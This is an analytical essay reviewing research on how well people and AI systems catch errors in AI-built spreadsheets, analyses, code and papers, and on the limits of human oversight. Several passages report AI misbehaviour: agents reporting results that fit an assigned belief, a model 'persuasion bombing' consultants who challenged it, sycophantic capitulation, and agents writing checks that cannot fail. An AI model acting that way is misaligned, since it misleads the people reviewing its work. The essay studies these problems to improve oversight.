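| Average per session | PISTA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Issues noticed | 2.12 | 1.75 |
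| Points made when explaining what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Sabouri and colleagues counted issues from screen recordings, so they measured error detection to some extent. But they didn't seed errors or report how many the agent made in each session, so the count doesn't give a detection rate. The count also includes issues the tool flagged, and they don't report the difference between 2.12 and 1.75 as statistically significant.

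They nevertheless write that users caught errors which a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed. They base this on reports from participants, several of whom said PISTA had drawn their attention to discrepancies they would otherwise have overlooked. The participants may be right, but people can't easily judge what they would have found without the tool. If the pauses had helped people catch and correct many more errors, we would expect the finished spreadsheets to be better, yet almost half of the requirements remained unmet with either version.

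The benefit for understanding is better supported. Participants gave fuller explanations of what PISTA had done, and the difference was statistically significant. Someone who understands how a spreadsheet works should be better able to review it later, though nobody tested this.

Participants also trusted PISTA more, which Sabouri and colleagues regard as an advantage. But one participant said that because of this trust they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. Since the finished spreadsheets were about equally good, the extra trust could easily become over-reliance. Sabouri and colleagues cite research by Zana Buçinca and others in which interfaces that made people think for themselves reduced over-reliance, but people preferred the less demanding versions, even though they performed worse with them.

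### Expert reviewers without an answer key

An analysis can mislead even when each step is defensible. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents a dataset and a question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Some agents' instructions described a belief that it does, and other agents' instructions described the opposite belief. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one.

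The agents tended to report results that matched their assigned beliefs. Some of the gap between agents with different beliefs remained when the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link for the agents to find.

Miao and colleagues then asked people with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field to judge 40 of the 160 reported analyses. Three people judged each one, without knowing that an AI agent had produced it. They read the question, a description of the data and a structured summary of the method, then decided whether the analysis contained an error so serious that nobody should trust the estimate.

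Of the 40 analyses, 31 (78%) received a pass from at least two of the three reviewers. Individual reviewers passed 69% on average. The reviewers' agreement was 0.30 on the AC1 scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce.

An AC1 of 0.30 at this pass rate means two reviewers of the same analysis gave the same verdict only about 60% of the time. The published figures are consistent with all three reviewers passing 14 analyses, all three rejecting two, and the reviewers splitting over the other 24. If each reviewer had passed 69% of the analyses at random, all three would on average have passed about 13, rejected about one, and split over about 26. The verdicts therefore seem to have depended very little on which analysis the reviewer was reading.

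The researchers did not seed the errors, so they had no known right answers to compare the verdicts with. When the reviewers split, those who passed the analysis may have missed a real error, or the one who rejected it may have raised a false alarm. They may also have noticed the same weakness and disagreed about whether it was serious.

Low agreement limits how accurate the reviewers can have been. If each analysis has one right verdict, at least one of the three reviewers was wrong in each of the 24 split cases, so at most 80% of the 120 verdicts were right. The true figure could be much lower, because all three reviewers can agree and be wrong. Miao and colleagues conclude that most of the analyses were methodologically sound, but the verdicts are too inconsistent to establish that.

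The reviewers saw one model and not the other 99, so reading the summaries more carefully would not have shown them that an agent had picked a result that suited its assigned belief. Researchers seldom record every model they try, but an agent can log them all, so it makes sense to ask for the log as well as the report when reviewing an AI-built analysis.

### Bugs in AI-written code

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with bugs in AI-written code. It analyses 2,636 sessions in which 917 students in an introductory programming course wrote prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. When the model produced a correct program, the researchers' system usually added a small bug before the student saw it.

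Students more often edited the code themselves in response to these seeded bugs, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed. When the program was wrong because of the model or the prompt, they more often rewrote the prompt. But the students could see that the program had failed a test, so the experiment measured repair rather than detection. The system also used only bugs that the tests could catch, but in practice reviewers matter most for bugs that the tests miss.

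*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment by Singh, Sovrano and colleagues that comes closer to ordinary review. In it, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code change. Some of the changes were incorrect, and developers accepted more of these when the code was more complex. This is worrying for AI-built work, given how large and intricate some of the workbooks described earlier were.

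### The same errors with different labels

Singh and colleagues also told some developers that a person had written the code change and others that AI had. They found no statistically supported effect of this label on the developers' decisions. This seems to be the only recent experiment to compare how often reviewers accept the same errors under both labels, and it involved code, not spreadsheets or data analyses.

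Two other experiments used identical faulty code under both labels but didn't report how many faults people found. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained seeded bugs. A sentence in the description saying whether the author had used AI made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author, or to how many comments they wrote. However, they rated the same code lower when its author had a junior job title.

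Nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code, so people less familiar with it might react differently. Butler and colleagues didn't test whether each engineer had noticed the sentence, so some may have overlooked it. At first, some engineers wrote no comments, even on code with seeded bugs, so the researchers began to require at least one. Those who wrote nothing may not have looked properly, or they may have looked and found nothing.

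*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of it, but labels attributed some parts to a fictional AI tool. Participants spent longer looking at the labelled code, up to 60% longer when it was complex, but their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly. Each label showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used the prompts in their review, so some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with the prompts.

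| Experiment | Reviewers | Effect of the AI label | Measured whether errors got through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 385 developers | None supported by the data | Yes |
| Butler and colleagues | 447 engineers | None detected on ratings or number of comments | No |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners | Longer looking, similar thoroughness | No |

Tang and colleagues got the opposite result in an older experiment. They gave 28 people code written by an AI model and told only some of them where it came from. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) reports that those who knew searched harder and did better at checking and repairing the code. Singh's experiment had almost 14 times as many participants, so it is better evidence about decisions to accept or reject a change. But a label might still help people who have to find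 and repair the errors themselves.

Reviewers who look for longer don't necessarily find more errors. In Bishop and McDaid's study, professionals looked twice at a spending limit that was wrong, and most still failed to correct it.

### When the AI argues back

A reviewer who suspects an error may ask the AI system to explain or recheck its answer. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo and colleagues, examines what happened when consultants did this. The study involved 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, according to Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026). When they challenged the model's analysis, it defended its answer more forcefully instead of reconsidering, with appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model produced large amounts of data and analysis that nobody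 had requested.

The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". The consultants were checking the model's work, so they weren't over-relying on it at that point, and some may have been right to be suspicious. A reviewer could notice an error and then drop the objection because the model's replies were persuasive. The error would then get through review in much the same way as a hard-to-prove Cassandra error.

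Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, went too far in telling MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", because a reviewer can check a figure against the data without asking the model anything. Downes objects that the consultants used OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 and doubts that their task had a correct answer. If it didn't, we can't tell whether the consultants who accepted the model's arguments made a mistake.

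An AI model can also agree too readily when a reviewer challenges it. In ICAEW's *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026), Ian Schnoor, who runs the Financial Modeling Institute, describes asking an AI system to check a workbook for links to other files. It gave the wrong answer, and when Schnoor pointed out that there were links, it replied, "You're so right. How did I miss that?" Whether a model defends its answer or agrees at once, its reply is weak evidence about the spreadsheet, so the reviewer still has to check the cells.

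### The ICAEW checklist

ICAEW, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, published that article in June 2026 with a 13-item checklist for reviewing AI-built financial models. It relies on Schnoor's experience and cites no study. Some items nevertheless match problems that researchers have found:

| What the reviewer should check | Related evidence |
|---|---|
| No hard-coded numbers inside formulas | Several AI tools typed in values where formulas belonged, though newer agents seem to do this less |
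| Built-in checks that work in every period | Agents have produced checks that can't fail and summaries that miss broken checks |
| Formulas that stay the same across months or years | Reviewers often look at the first cell in a row and skip the copies |
| No overly long or complex formulas | Panko's reviewers found fewer errors in longer formulas |
| No hidden sheets, rows or columns, and no unnecessary links to other files | One agent overlooked a tenancy that a filter had hidden, but there are no figures on how often agents hide things themselves |
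| All the main sections present, with inputs and outputs easy to tell apart | Agents usually deliver tidy workbooks even when the answers are wrong |
| A balance sheet that balances without a forced figure, complete debt schedules, reasonable depreciation, realistic capacity and no unexplained negative balances | Poor professional judgement was a common cause of inaccurate attempts in one large test, but nobody has counted these particular mistakes |

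The checklist has no item for misread instructions, the most common cause of wrong answers in that test. A model can pass all 13 checks and still answer a question its user didn't ask, so the reviewer also needs the original request.

ICAEW also suggests giving the AI the same request in slightly different words and comparing the results. If they conflict, at least one is wrong. Matching results can still both be wrong, because the AI may have misread the request in the same way both times, just as two human builders can.

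Nobody seems to have tested whether people who use this checklist find more errors. It may not help, since in Porter and Votta's earlier work, people who inspected specifications with a checklist did no better than people without instructions. Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving two groups of accountants the same AI-built model with known errors, giving only one group the checklist, and counting the errors and false alarms each group reports.

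## AI tools as additional reviewers

An AI system can review a spreadsheet, program or analysis at little cost, before or after a person does. In recent tests, the best AI reviewers found about 70% to 80% of the known errors in research papers and code, including some that people had missed. But people who start from an AI's review don't always find more errors than people working alone, and someone has to separate real errors from false alarms.

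### A judge with the answer key

The Gemini 2.5 Pro judge that scores workbooks in MBABench, the financial modelling test described earlier, is one of the few AI spreadsheet reviewers that researchers have tested closely. Yen and colleagues seeded correct workbooks with errors, and their published table shows that the judge caught 50 of 54. It caught all 11 errors in the accuracy category, such as a wrong final figure or a reversed sign. Two of the four it missed were formulas that needed an absolute reference, which stays on the same cell when someone copies the formula. The other two were faulty colour schemes.

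The judge also flagged the two workbooks that had correct results but were built incorrectly. It described the answers in the workbook with the misplaced range of quarters as "coincidentally unaffected".

On workbooks built by AI agents, the judge agreed with experts 92% of the time. A judge that passed everything would also agree with them fairly often, because most of the work they checked was acceptable. Yen and colleagues therefore also report a balanced accuracy of 0.88, which is the average of the success rates on faulty and acceptable items, and an F1 score of 0.85, which combines the detection rate with the share of reports that are right. If the F1 score refers to faults, the three figures imply that the judge caught roughly four in five faults and wrongly reported about 3% of the acceptable items.

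However, the judge had the correct solution to compare with, and an office reviewer normally doesn't have one. Two MBAs and three finance professionals also spent more than 700 hours refining its criteria, seeding errors and annotating workbooks. In the second version of the benchmark, Poeltl and colleagues check the final answers against the solution with fixed rules instead of an AI judge. A newer judge still marks 109 other criteria, and a workbook can pass with a few violations because some may be the judge's false alarms.

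### Spreadsheets and accounts without an answer key

Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, gave 20 AI models a small profit-and-loss sheet for a computer chip factory, with 12 seeded errors. The models found between two and 12 errors, with an average of eight, or 67%, slightly above the 60% for people working alone. But these errors were fairly obvious, and some were only misspelt labels. Several models still missed a price of 50 that should have been 500.

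A harder sheet contained formulas for classifying triangles, with four seeded logic errors. Two formulas returned the wrong side of the triangle, and no model detected or corrected either. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. Thorne's scoring also didn't penalise false alarms.

*FinVerBench* (2026) tested 14 configurations of AI models on 62 financial statements with a seeded error and 43 without one. Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors and raised no false alarms. Nine of the 14 configurations reported errors far too readily, and across all 14, the share of correct statements wrongly reported ranged from 0% to 100%. A model that reports every statement would also have a perfect detection rate, so that rate alone can't distinguish it from Claude Sonnet 4.

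The arithmetic behind the false alarms was usually right. The models found real discrepancies between the items shown in a simplified statement but mistook them for accounting errors.

### Seeded errors in research papers

Newer models have been tested more on research papers, which are written data analyses. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy for the AI models, so Litvak made a harder one, partly by deleting information that a reader would need. For example, Litvak deleted the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers calculated their main measure.

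The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the weakest, a commercial review tool, found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. One paper was missing its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged this. AI reviewers evidently have trouble noticing omissions, as people do.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and used an AI judge to match the comments to the errors but only spot-checked the matches by hand. Litvak reports that a University of Chicago group got a similar best result, 71.6%, with errors in papers from eight subject areas.

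Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured false alarms as well as detection. They inserted 357 errors into 30 papers and also had the AI systems review unaltered copies. The best detection rates were 71% on astrophysics papers and 81% on machine learning papers. False-alarm rates on the unaltered copies were below 10% for most systems, so a high detection rate doesn't have to come with many false alarms. The systems generally found blatant errors more often than subtle ones.

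The choice of model mattered most. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee's report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate from 12% to 37% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 37% to 53%, but made almost no difference to GPT-5.5's. With the detailed instructions, Claude found 79% of the numerical errors by reading alone and 91% when it could also run code.

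### Bugs from real projects

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 bugs that people had found in open-source projects and traced each one to the code change that introduced it. AI agents then reviewed those changes without being told that each one contained a bug.

The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in one of its first five comments 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, which is about five months older, scored 47.7%. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on code from a large company, where reviewers more often needed information about the project that wasn't in the changed lines.

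Agents often opened the right file and still missed the bug. They inspected the buggy file in 95.6% of reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Misleading notes also caused agents to miss bugs. In one case, the description of the change and a comment in the code both described the intended behavior, and every model accepted a faulty condition that did something else.

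| Test | What the AI reviewed | Known errors | Found by the best AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yen and colleagues | Financial workbooks, with the solution | 54 | 93% (only one tested) |
| Thorne | A simple spreadsheet | 12 | 100% |
| *FinVerBench* | Financial statements | 62 | 100% |
| Litvak | Psychology papers | 100 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics papers | 177 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning papers | 180 | 81% |
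| Yang and colleagues | Changes to open-source code | 1,000 | 72% (first five comments) |

These rates are higher than the 60% for people reviewing spreadsheets, but the materials and errors differ too much for a direct comparison. For most tests, the table also shows only the best of several systems, while the 60% is an average over people.

### Errors that only one kind of reviewer finds

In the test by Yang and colleagues, human reviewers had missed half of the bugs, which were discovered only after the project had accepted the change. The best agent found 64.2% of these missed bugs, which is good evidence that an AI reviewer can catch errors that people miss.

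Yang and colleagues also report that people caught 50% of the bugs, and that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1%. Both figures depend on how they built the test, which has equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and bugs that reviewers had missed. People therefore score 50% automatically, and the 82.1% is that half plus the 64.2% of the other half that the agent caught. The test doesn't include bugs that nobody ever found.

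For evidence of what AI reviewers miss, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026), in *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, compared human and AI reviews of 72 data analyses by graduate students. About five other students had reviewed each analysis, and the instructor had checked their points and added more. Four AI agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reviewed the same reports and code. Each agent raised only about a third of the issues that people had raised, and all four missed 271 of them:

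| Type of issue that only people raised | Number |
|---|---|
| Argument and narrative | 79 |
| Interpretation of the results | 77 |
| Presentation, such as unclear figures | 60 |
| How to improve the model | 40 |
| Knowledge of the subject or data | 15 |

Some of these issues are serious errors, such as rejecting a hypothesis and then drawing a positive conclusion from the same statistical result. Others, like a missing caption, wouldn't mislead anyone about the answer.

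The agents found code problems that people had overlooked. In one disease model, a variable that should have counted new infections counted recoveries instead. The program ran normally, so a reader of the report would have had no reason to suspect an error.

Each agent's one-third share understates how well it did, because it was compared with the combined review of about five students and the instructor. Lee and colleagues also used AI to match the issues. When they checked a set of matches, they judged 75% clearly right, 7.4% wrong and the rest debatable.

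Instructions changed what the agents looked for, but made no clear difference to how many of the issues raised by human reviewers they found. An agent with a checklist pointed out a missing comparison with simpler models in about 13 of 16 projects from one semester, while the agent without one never did. The agent without a checklist found mistakes in the code more consistently. Checklists may direct an AI reviewer's attention toward some problems and away from others, as researchers have suspected they do for people.

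In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms that human reviewers and three AI models had made of 82 scientific papers. They rated whether each criticism was correct, important and well supported. On a score combining all three, GPT-5.2 got 60.0%, and the best-rated human reviewer of each paper averaged 48.2%. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated humans, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. Because the AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms per paper, while people wrote almost nine on average, they may have left out weaker points that a person would have included.

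About 26% of the AI criticisms were about an issue that no human reviewer had raised. But the overlap between different AI models was 21%, compared with 3% between people. A second AI reviewer therefore seems likely to add less than a second person, at least on papers like these.

Using a different AI model still helps. Litvak ran the same models three times without finding additional errors, but pooling different systems raised the total from 71 to 93 out of 100. If the systems had missed errors independently, together they would have found nearly all of them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had AI models check data-analysis tasks that experts had already corrected. The best model identified 13 of 24 problems, and five models together identified 20.

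### Rules that the file does not contain

Some errors can't be found by adding reviewers of any kind, because the information needed to recognise them isn't in the file. A common example is a *day-count convention*, the rule for turning a yearly interest rate into interest for a shorter period. Suppose a company borrows $1 million at 6% and has to calculate the interest for January:

| Rule in the loan contract | Interest for January |
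|---|---|
| Actual days, 365-day year | $5,095.89 |
| Actual days, 360-day year | $5,166.67 |
| 30-day months, 360-day year | $5,000.00 |

Suppose two companies have identical spreadsheets that divide by 365, but only one has a contract that specifies a 365-day year. A reviewer who sees only the spreadsheets can't tell which one is correct. Accepting both lets an error through at one company, while reporting both gives the other a false alarm. Even a more skilled reviewer would need to read the contract to tell the two cases apart.

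One task in Thorne's paper asked AI models to calculate interest by the "bank method", and Thorne marked most models' answers wrong. But the paper defines the method with 30-day months in one place and actual days in another, and Thorne accepted formulas of both kinds. For January, the two kinds give results that differ by $166.67.

In small experiments by Zietsman (2026), AI tools reviewed short functions that each broke a professional rule. Claude caught an insurance calculation with the wrong day count in all five attempts, apparently because the number 365 typed into the code looked suspicious. It never caught a function that estimated interest rates along a straight line instead of using logarithms, as is the convention in the bond market. That code looked normal, and Claude raised an unrelated concern each time. Four AI tools also missed a violation of a medical coding rule in every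 attempt.

Zietsman chose the bugs to test this idea, so the results don't show how common such failures are. In the first version of one experiment, comments in the code stated the rules, and Zietsman had to remove them because they gave the reviewer a specification to check against. This suggests giving the AI reviewer the original request and any relevant contract or policy along with the file. The AI models in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* had the written instructions for each task, so they could notice when a program filtered the data in a way that wasn't in the instructions.

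### People who start from an AI's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested whether an AI review helps developers find more problems. Their 29 participants, nearly all working developers, completed 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems, ranging from logic bugs to confusing structure. For a third of the reviews, participants had no AI help. For another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4). For the rest, they received a review that the researchers had prepared to cover every planted problem but presented as automatic.

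Developers found a median of 50% of the seeded problems with or without ChatGPT's review. With the review, they reported a larger number of minor problems, but the number of serious ones did not increase.

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the seeded problems on average, and the developers who started from them added very little. If they had searched as well as developers did without help, and their misses had been independent of ChatGPT's, the final reviews would have contained about 71% of the problems. Instead, they kept most of ChatGPT's comments and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. Across all the reviews, developers commented on 484 different lines without AI help and 371 when they started from ChatGPT's reviews.

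The AI reviews didn't save time either, even when they covered every seeded problem, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own. That should keep their search for problems independent, although the experiment didn't test this.

Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2025) got a less favourable result for AI in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published social science results and looked for errors in the analyses. Some teams worked without AI, some could use it, and some had an AI system do the work with minimal guidance. Human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced the results about equally often, and the AI-led teams did much worse. Human-only teams also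 found more major errors, averaging 0.7 more per team than AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than AI-led teams.

Both experiments used models that are now far out of date. A better model would put more real errors on the list that people start from, but people might search even less for themselves.

### From OpenAI's critic to audit agents

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, published by OpenAI in 2024, reports a more positive result. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code written by ChatGPT. This critic caught more bugs than the contractors the company paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, so they helped mainly by reducing the false alarms.

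More recent systems also let people question the AI reviewer. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that records every step of its work, along with "audit agents" that can search those records and rerun analyses. In its study, people had an hour to check an AI-written paper with 36 inserted errors. Some had only the paper and its code, and others could also use an audit agent. According to the abstract, those with the audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors.

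This benefit is much larger than in any of the earlier experiments, but part of it may come from how hard the task was without help. If all the valid errors were among the 36 inserted ones, people without an audit agent could have found only two or three on average, or at most about 7%, compared with roughly 60% in the spreadsheet experiments. The paper's introduction also gives a lower ratio of nine for the proportion of findings that matched an inserted error.

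The audit agent could also use the detailed research records, which the other group didn't have, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI help from that of better information. Queen and colleagues were also testing their own system. Even so, the result suggests that AI help is most valuable when there is far more material than a person can read in the time available, as there often is with AI-built work.

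### The time that false alarms take

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found that developers in industry spent extra effort on automated comments and still needed human reviews. It found no conclusive evidence of time saved.

How much time a tool wastes depends on how many errors the work contains. Suppose a spreadsheet has 200 distinct formulas, two of them wrong, and an AI reviewer finds 70% of errors and wrongly reports 5% of correct formulas. On average, it will report 1.4 real errors and about ten false alarms. If each report takes ten minutes to check, a person will need almost two hours to check them all. Reading all 200 formulas would take one to two hours at the speeds recommended for code. If the tool wrongly reported only 1% of correct formulas, there would be about two false alarms, and checking all the reports would take a little over half an hour.

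Pooling several AI reviewers makes this worse. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. All the systems together made 3,641, or about 364 per paper. Many of these must be duplicates, and some point out real problems that were in the papers from the start, but somebody has to read them to find out. At two minutes each, that would take about 12 hours per paper, compared with less than two for the best system alone. In the extra ten hours, the reader would find about two more seeded errors per paper.

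An AI system can merge the comments into one short list, but this seems to lose much of the benefit. When Yang and colleagues had an agent combine reviews from three different models, the detection rate rose by 1.2 percentage points for bugs human reviewers had caught and 3.8 points for bugs they had missed. The combined review cost more than three times as much as a single one.

False alarms can look like a minor problem in tests where errors are common. In *FinVerBench*, 62 of the 105 statements contain an error, so the same imaginary tool, with its 70% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, would report about 43 real errors and only two false alarms.

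## Does the spreadsheet evidence apply to AI oversight?

Most of the evidence on review comes from people who checked small spreadsheets that other people had built. Applying it to AI-built work takes an argument with four premises:

1. Careful reviewers miss a large share of the errors in artifacts that people build.
2. AI-built artifacts contain consequential errors of the kinds that people miss.
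3. People review AI-built work no better than they review work built by people.
4. The review methods an office can afford narrow the gap without closing it.

If all four are true, human review alone doesn't make AI-built artifacts reliable. An artifact is reliable here if the chance of an error that would change a decision is low enough for the person making the decision to accept. People can accept more risk in a household budget than in a bank's trading model, so the conclusion matters most when the stakes are high.

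### Small spreadsheets and student reviewers

Many of the reviewers in the studies supporting the first premise were students, and most of the spreadsheets they checked were small. But professionals and experienced users also missed many errors. Professionals in Bishop and McDaid's study corrected 72% of the errors, and experienced users in Anderson's study found only 37%. The small spreadsheets probably made the task easier. At the speeds recommended for reviewing code, reading 1,000 distinct formulas takes five to ten hours, and few offices give a reviewer that much time.

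A harder objection to answer is that researchers count all errors equally, while reviewers may catch most of the ones that matter. An article from the Society of Actuaries (2008) offers some support for this, reporting that people who knew how common errors are in spreadsheets caught more of their own, "especially material ones", though it gives no figures.

An error can have a large effect and still be hard to see. The missing crew size on the Wall Task lowers the brick bid by 27%, yet every cell looks right. The size of an error helps a reviewer notice it only if the reviewer already has some idea of the answer, and people often build a model because they don't know what the answer should be. The main experiments sorted errors by type and not by how much they changed the result, so the detection rate for large errors is unknown. Researchers could calculate it from their existing data, because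 they know where they seeded each error.

### Fewer errors in larger files

The second premise could become false as AI systems improve. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs. Changes by agents introduced bugs slightly less often than changes by people, at every stage of a project. However, this method counts only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed, so it reveals little about subtle errors.

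On financial models, the best agent still got at least one answer wrong in 41% of its attempts at tasks of medium difficulty or above. Agents failed most often because they misread instructions. Gao and colleagues also conclude that a person still needs to resolve some bugs that depend on specialist knowledge or complex meaning. The premise therefore holds for difficult work at present, but may already be false for short, routine spreadsheets.

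A lower error rate makes a file safer only if the file doesn't grow to match. The earlier formula, in which *e* is the error rate and *n* the number of distinct formulas, needs only one addition, the share of errors that reviewers find (*d*). If errors are independent and reviewers add none of their own, the chance that at least one error remains is

P = 1 − (1 − *e*(1 − *d*))^*n*

The table uses the two detection rates from Panko's 1999 experiment, 63% for one person and 83% for a team of three:

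| Spreadsheet | Chance of an error before review | After one reviewer | After a team of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 formulas, 1% wrong | 63% | 31% | 16% |
| 1,000 formulas, 0.1% wrong | 63% | 31% | 16% |
| 100 formulas, 0.1% wrong | 10% | 4% | 2% |

The chance of an error before review is also 63%, but this is a coincidence. The first two rows match because the risk depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors left, and one reviewer leaves an average of 0.37 errors in either spreadsheet. To bring the risk in those rows below 5%, reviewers would have to find about 95% of the errors, more than Panko's teams found.

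The number of files matters too. If an office produces ten spreadsheets like the one in the first row, about three will contain an error after one person has reviewed each. If it uses better AI to produce 100 spreadsheets like the one in the last row, about four will contain an error after the same review. The reviewers will also have ten times as many files to read. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that companies should stop relying on people to review code, calls the resulting queue a bottleneck.

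The same paper also argues that human review of AI-written code provides "no genuine assurance" because reviewers approve whatever looks right. That may be true where people only skim the code. But a reviewer who finds 63% of the errors halves the chance of a faulty spreadsheet, to 31%. That is a good reason to keep reviewing, even though 31% is still too high for important decisions.

For AI-built work, calculating per workbook may be more realistic than calculating per formula, because one misread instruction can spoil hundreds of cells. Suppose 41% of workbooks each contain one error. If reviewers find 63% of these errors, 15% of the workbooks will still be wrong. Aurigemma and Panko's reviewers caught only 48% of errors caused by a wrong idea, and at that rate 21% of the workbooks will still be wrong. Both detection rates come from small student spreadsheets, so either could be too high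 or too low for workbooks with hundreds of cells.

### Distrust of AI-built work

People who distrust AI might check its work more carefully, which would make the third premise false. In a survey reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 64.9% of code reviewers gave AI-written changes a lower initial trust rating than changes written by people.

But distrust doesn't seem to help reviewers catch more errors. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), the full report of the experiment by Singh and colleagues described earlier, found no supported effect of an AI label on whether developers accepted incorrect changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-written changes received no review and that people often steered the agent instead of checking its code independently.

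Distrust may also fade as people get used to AI. Butler and colleagues discuss a study at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. Nearly all of the difference came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. Butler's own participants showed no such bias, and 97.8% of them used AI to write code.

In one setting, an AI label made people correct errors less. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10, when the fair mark was either 8 or 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI system had. The teachers could easily work out the fair mark because a list showed which answers were correct.

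When the mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from AI left it further from the fair mark than the other teachers did. The difference was 22% in the researchers' regression and 14% in the plain averages (1.59 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.39). When the mark was too high, the label made no detectable difference. Because the teachers could see the correct answers, this is evidence of over-reliance rather than difficulty in finding errors.

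This evidence supports the premise, but none of it comes from studies of spreadsheets. To test the premise directly, researchers could give two groups of accountants the same faulty workbook, tell one group that a colleague had built it and the other that AI had, and count the errors each group found.

### Work that is designed to be checked

Unlike most colleagues, an AI agent will document every step if someone asks. An office could tell it to keep formulas short, list its assumptions and show which cell satisfies each part of the request. This is a serious objection to the fourth premise, because such documentation takes very little effort to produce.

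Tests so far are only moderately encouraging. When Virk and Liu split AI-written analyses into clear steps and listed alternatives, business users did somewhat better but often struggled to reason about the analyses. Documentation can also repeat the original mistake. If an agent overlooks the words "crews of two", its list of requirements will probably omit them too. Every item on the list will then have a matching cell, so comparing the list with the workbook won't reveal the omission. The person who wrote the request should therefore make the list, or at least check it against the request before looking at the workbook.

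AI reviewers are another cheap method, and several of them together caught 93 of the 100 errors in Litvak's test. They do much worse at judging what a document should contain. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. It found that 24.6% of the human comments were about something missing, compared with 5.4% of the AI comments.

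The researchers then gave three AI reviewers the same changes and the full project. Together they raised only 132 (6.9%) of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised. Many of those concerns were matters of judgement, and the AI reviewers may have raised valid points that people had missed, so this figure isn't a detection rate for errors. But it suggests that AI reviewers can't yet replace a person who knows what the document is for.

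Researchers have also looked for simple procedures that would help people check models more capable than themselves, a problem they call *scalable oversight*. *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* describes two experiments in which such procedures gave no overall advantage to people who knew that the model was usually but not always right. The paper also reanalyses an earlier success and concludes that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. With spreadsheets, people may keep one such advantage for longer, since they know what they wanted the spreadsheet to do.

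### Machine-checked proofs

Some AI-built work needs no human reader. A *proof checker* is a program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. If it accepts a proof, nobody has to read the steps, however many there are or whatever system wrote them. The argument's conclusion still holds, because the work is reliable here thanks to the program, not human review. But proof checkers show that better human review isn't the only way to make AI-built work more reliable.

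A proof checker can show only that the work matches its specification. For the Wall Task, a programmer might specify that each bid must equal the cost of labour and materials plus 30%, and that labour hours must equal days multiplied by hours per day. An AI system could then prove that the spreadsheet meets this specification for every possible input. The proof would be valid, but the bid would be too low because the specification leaves out the crew size.

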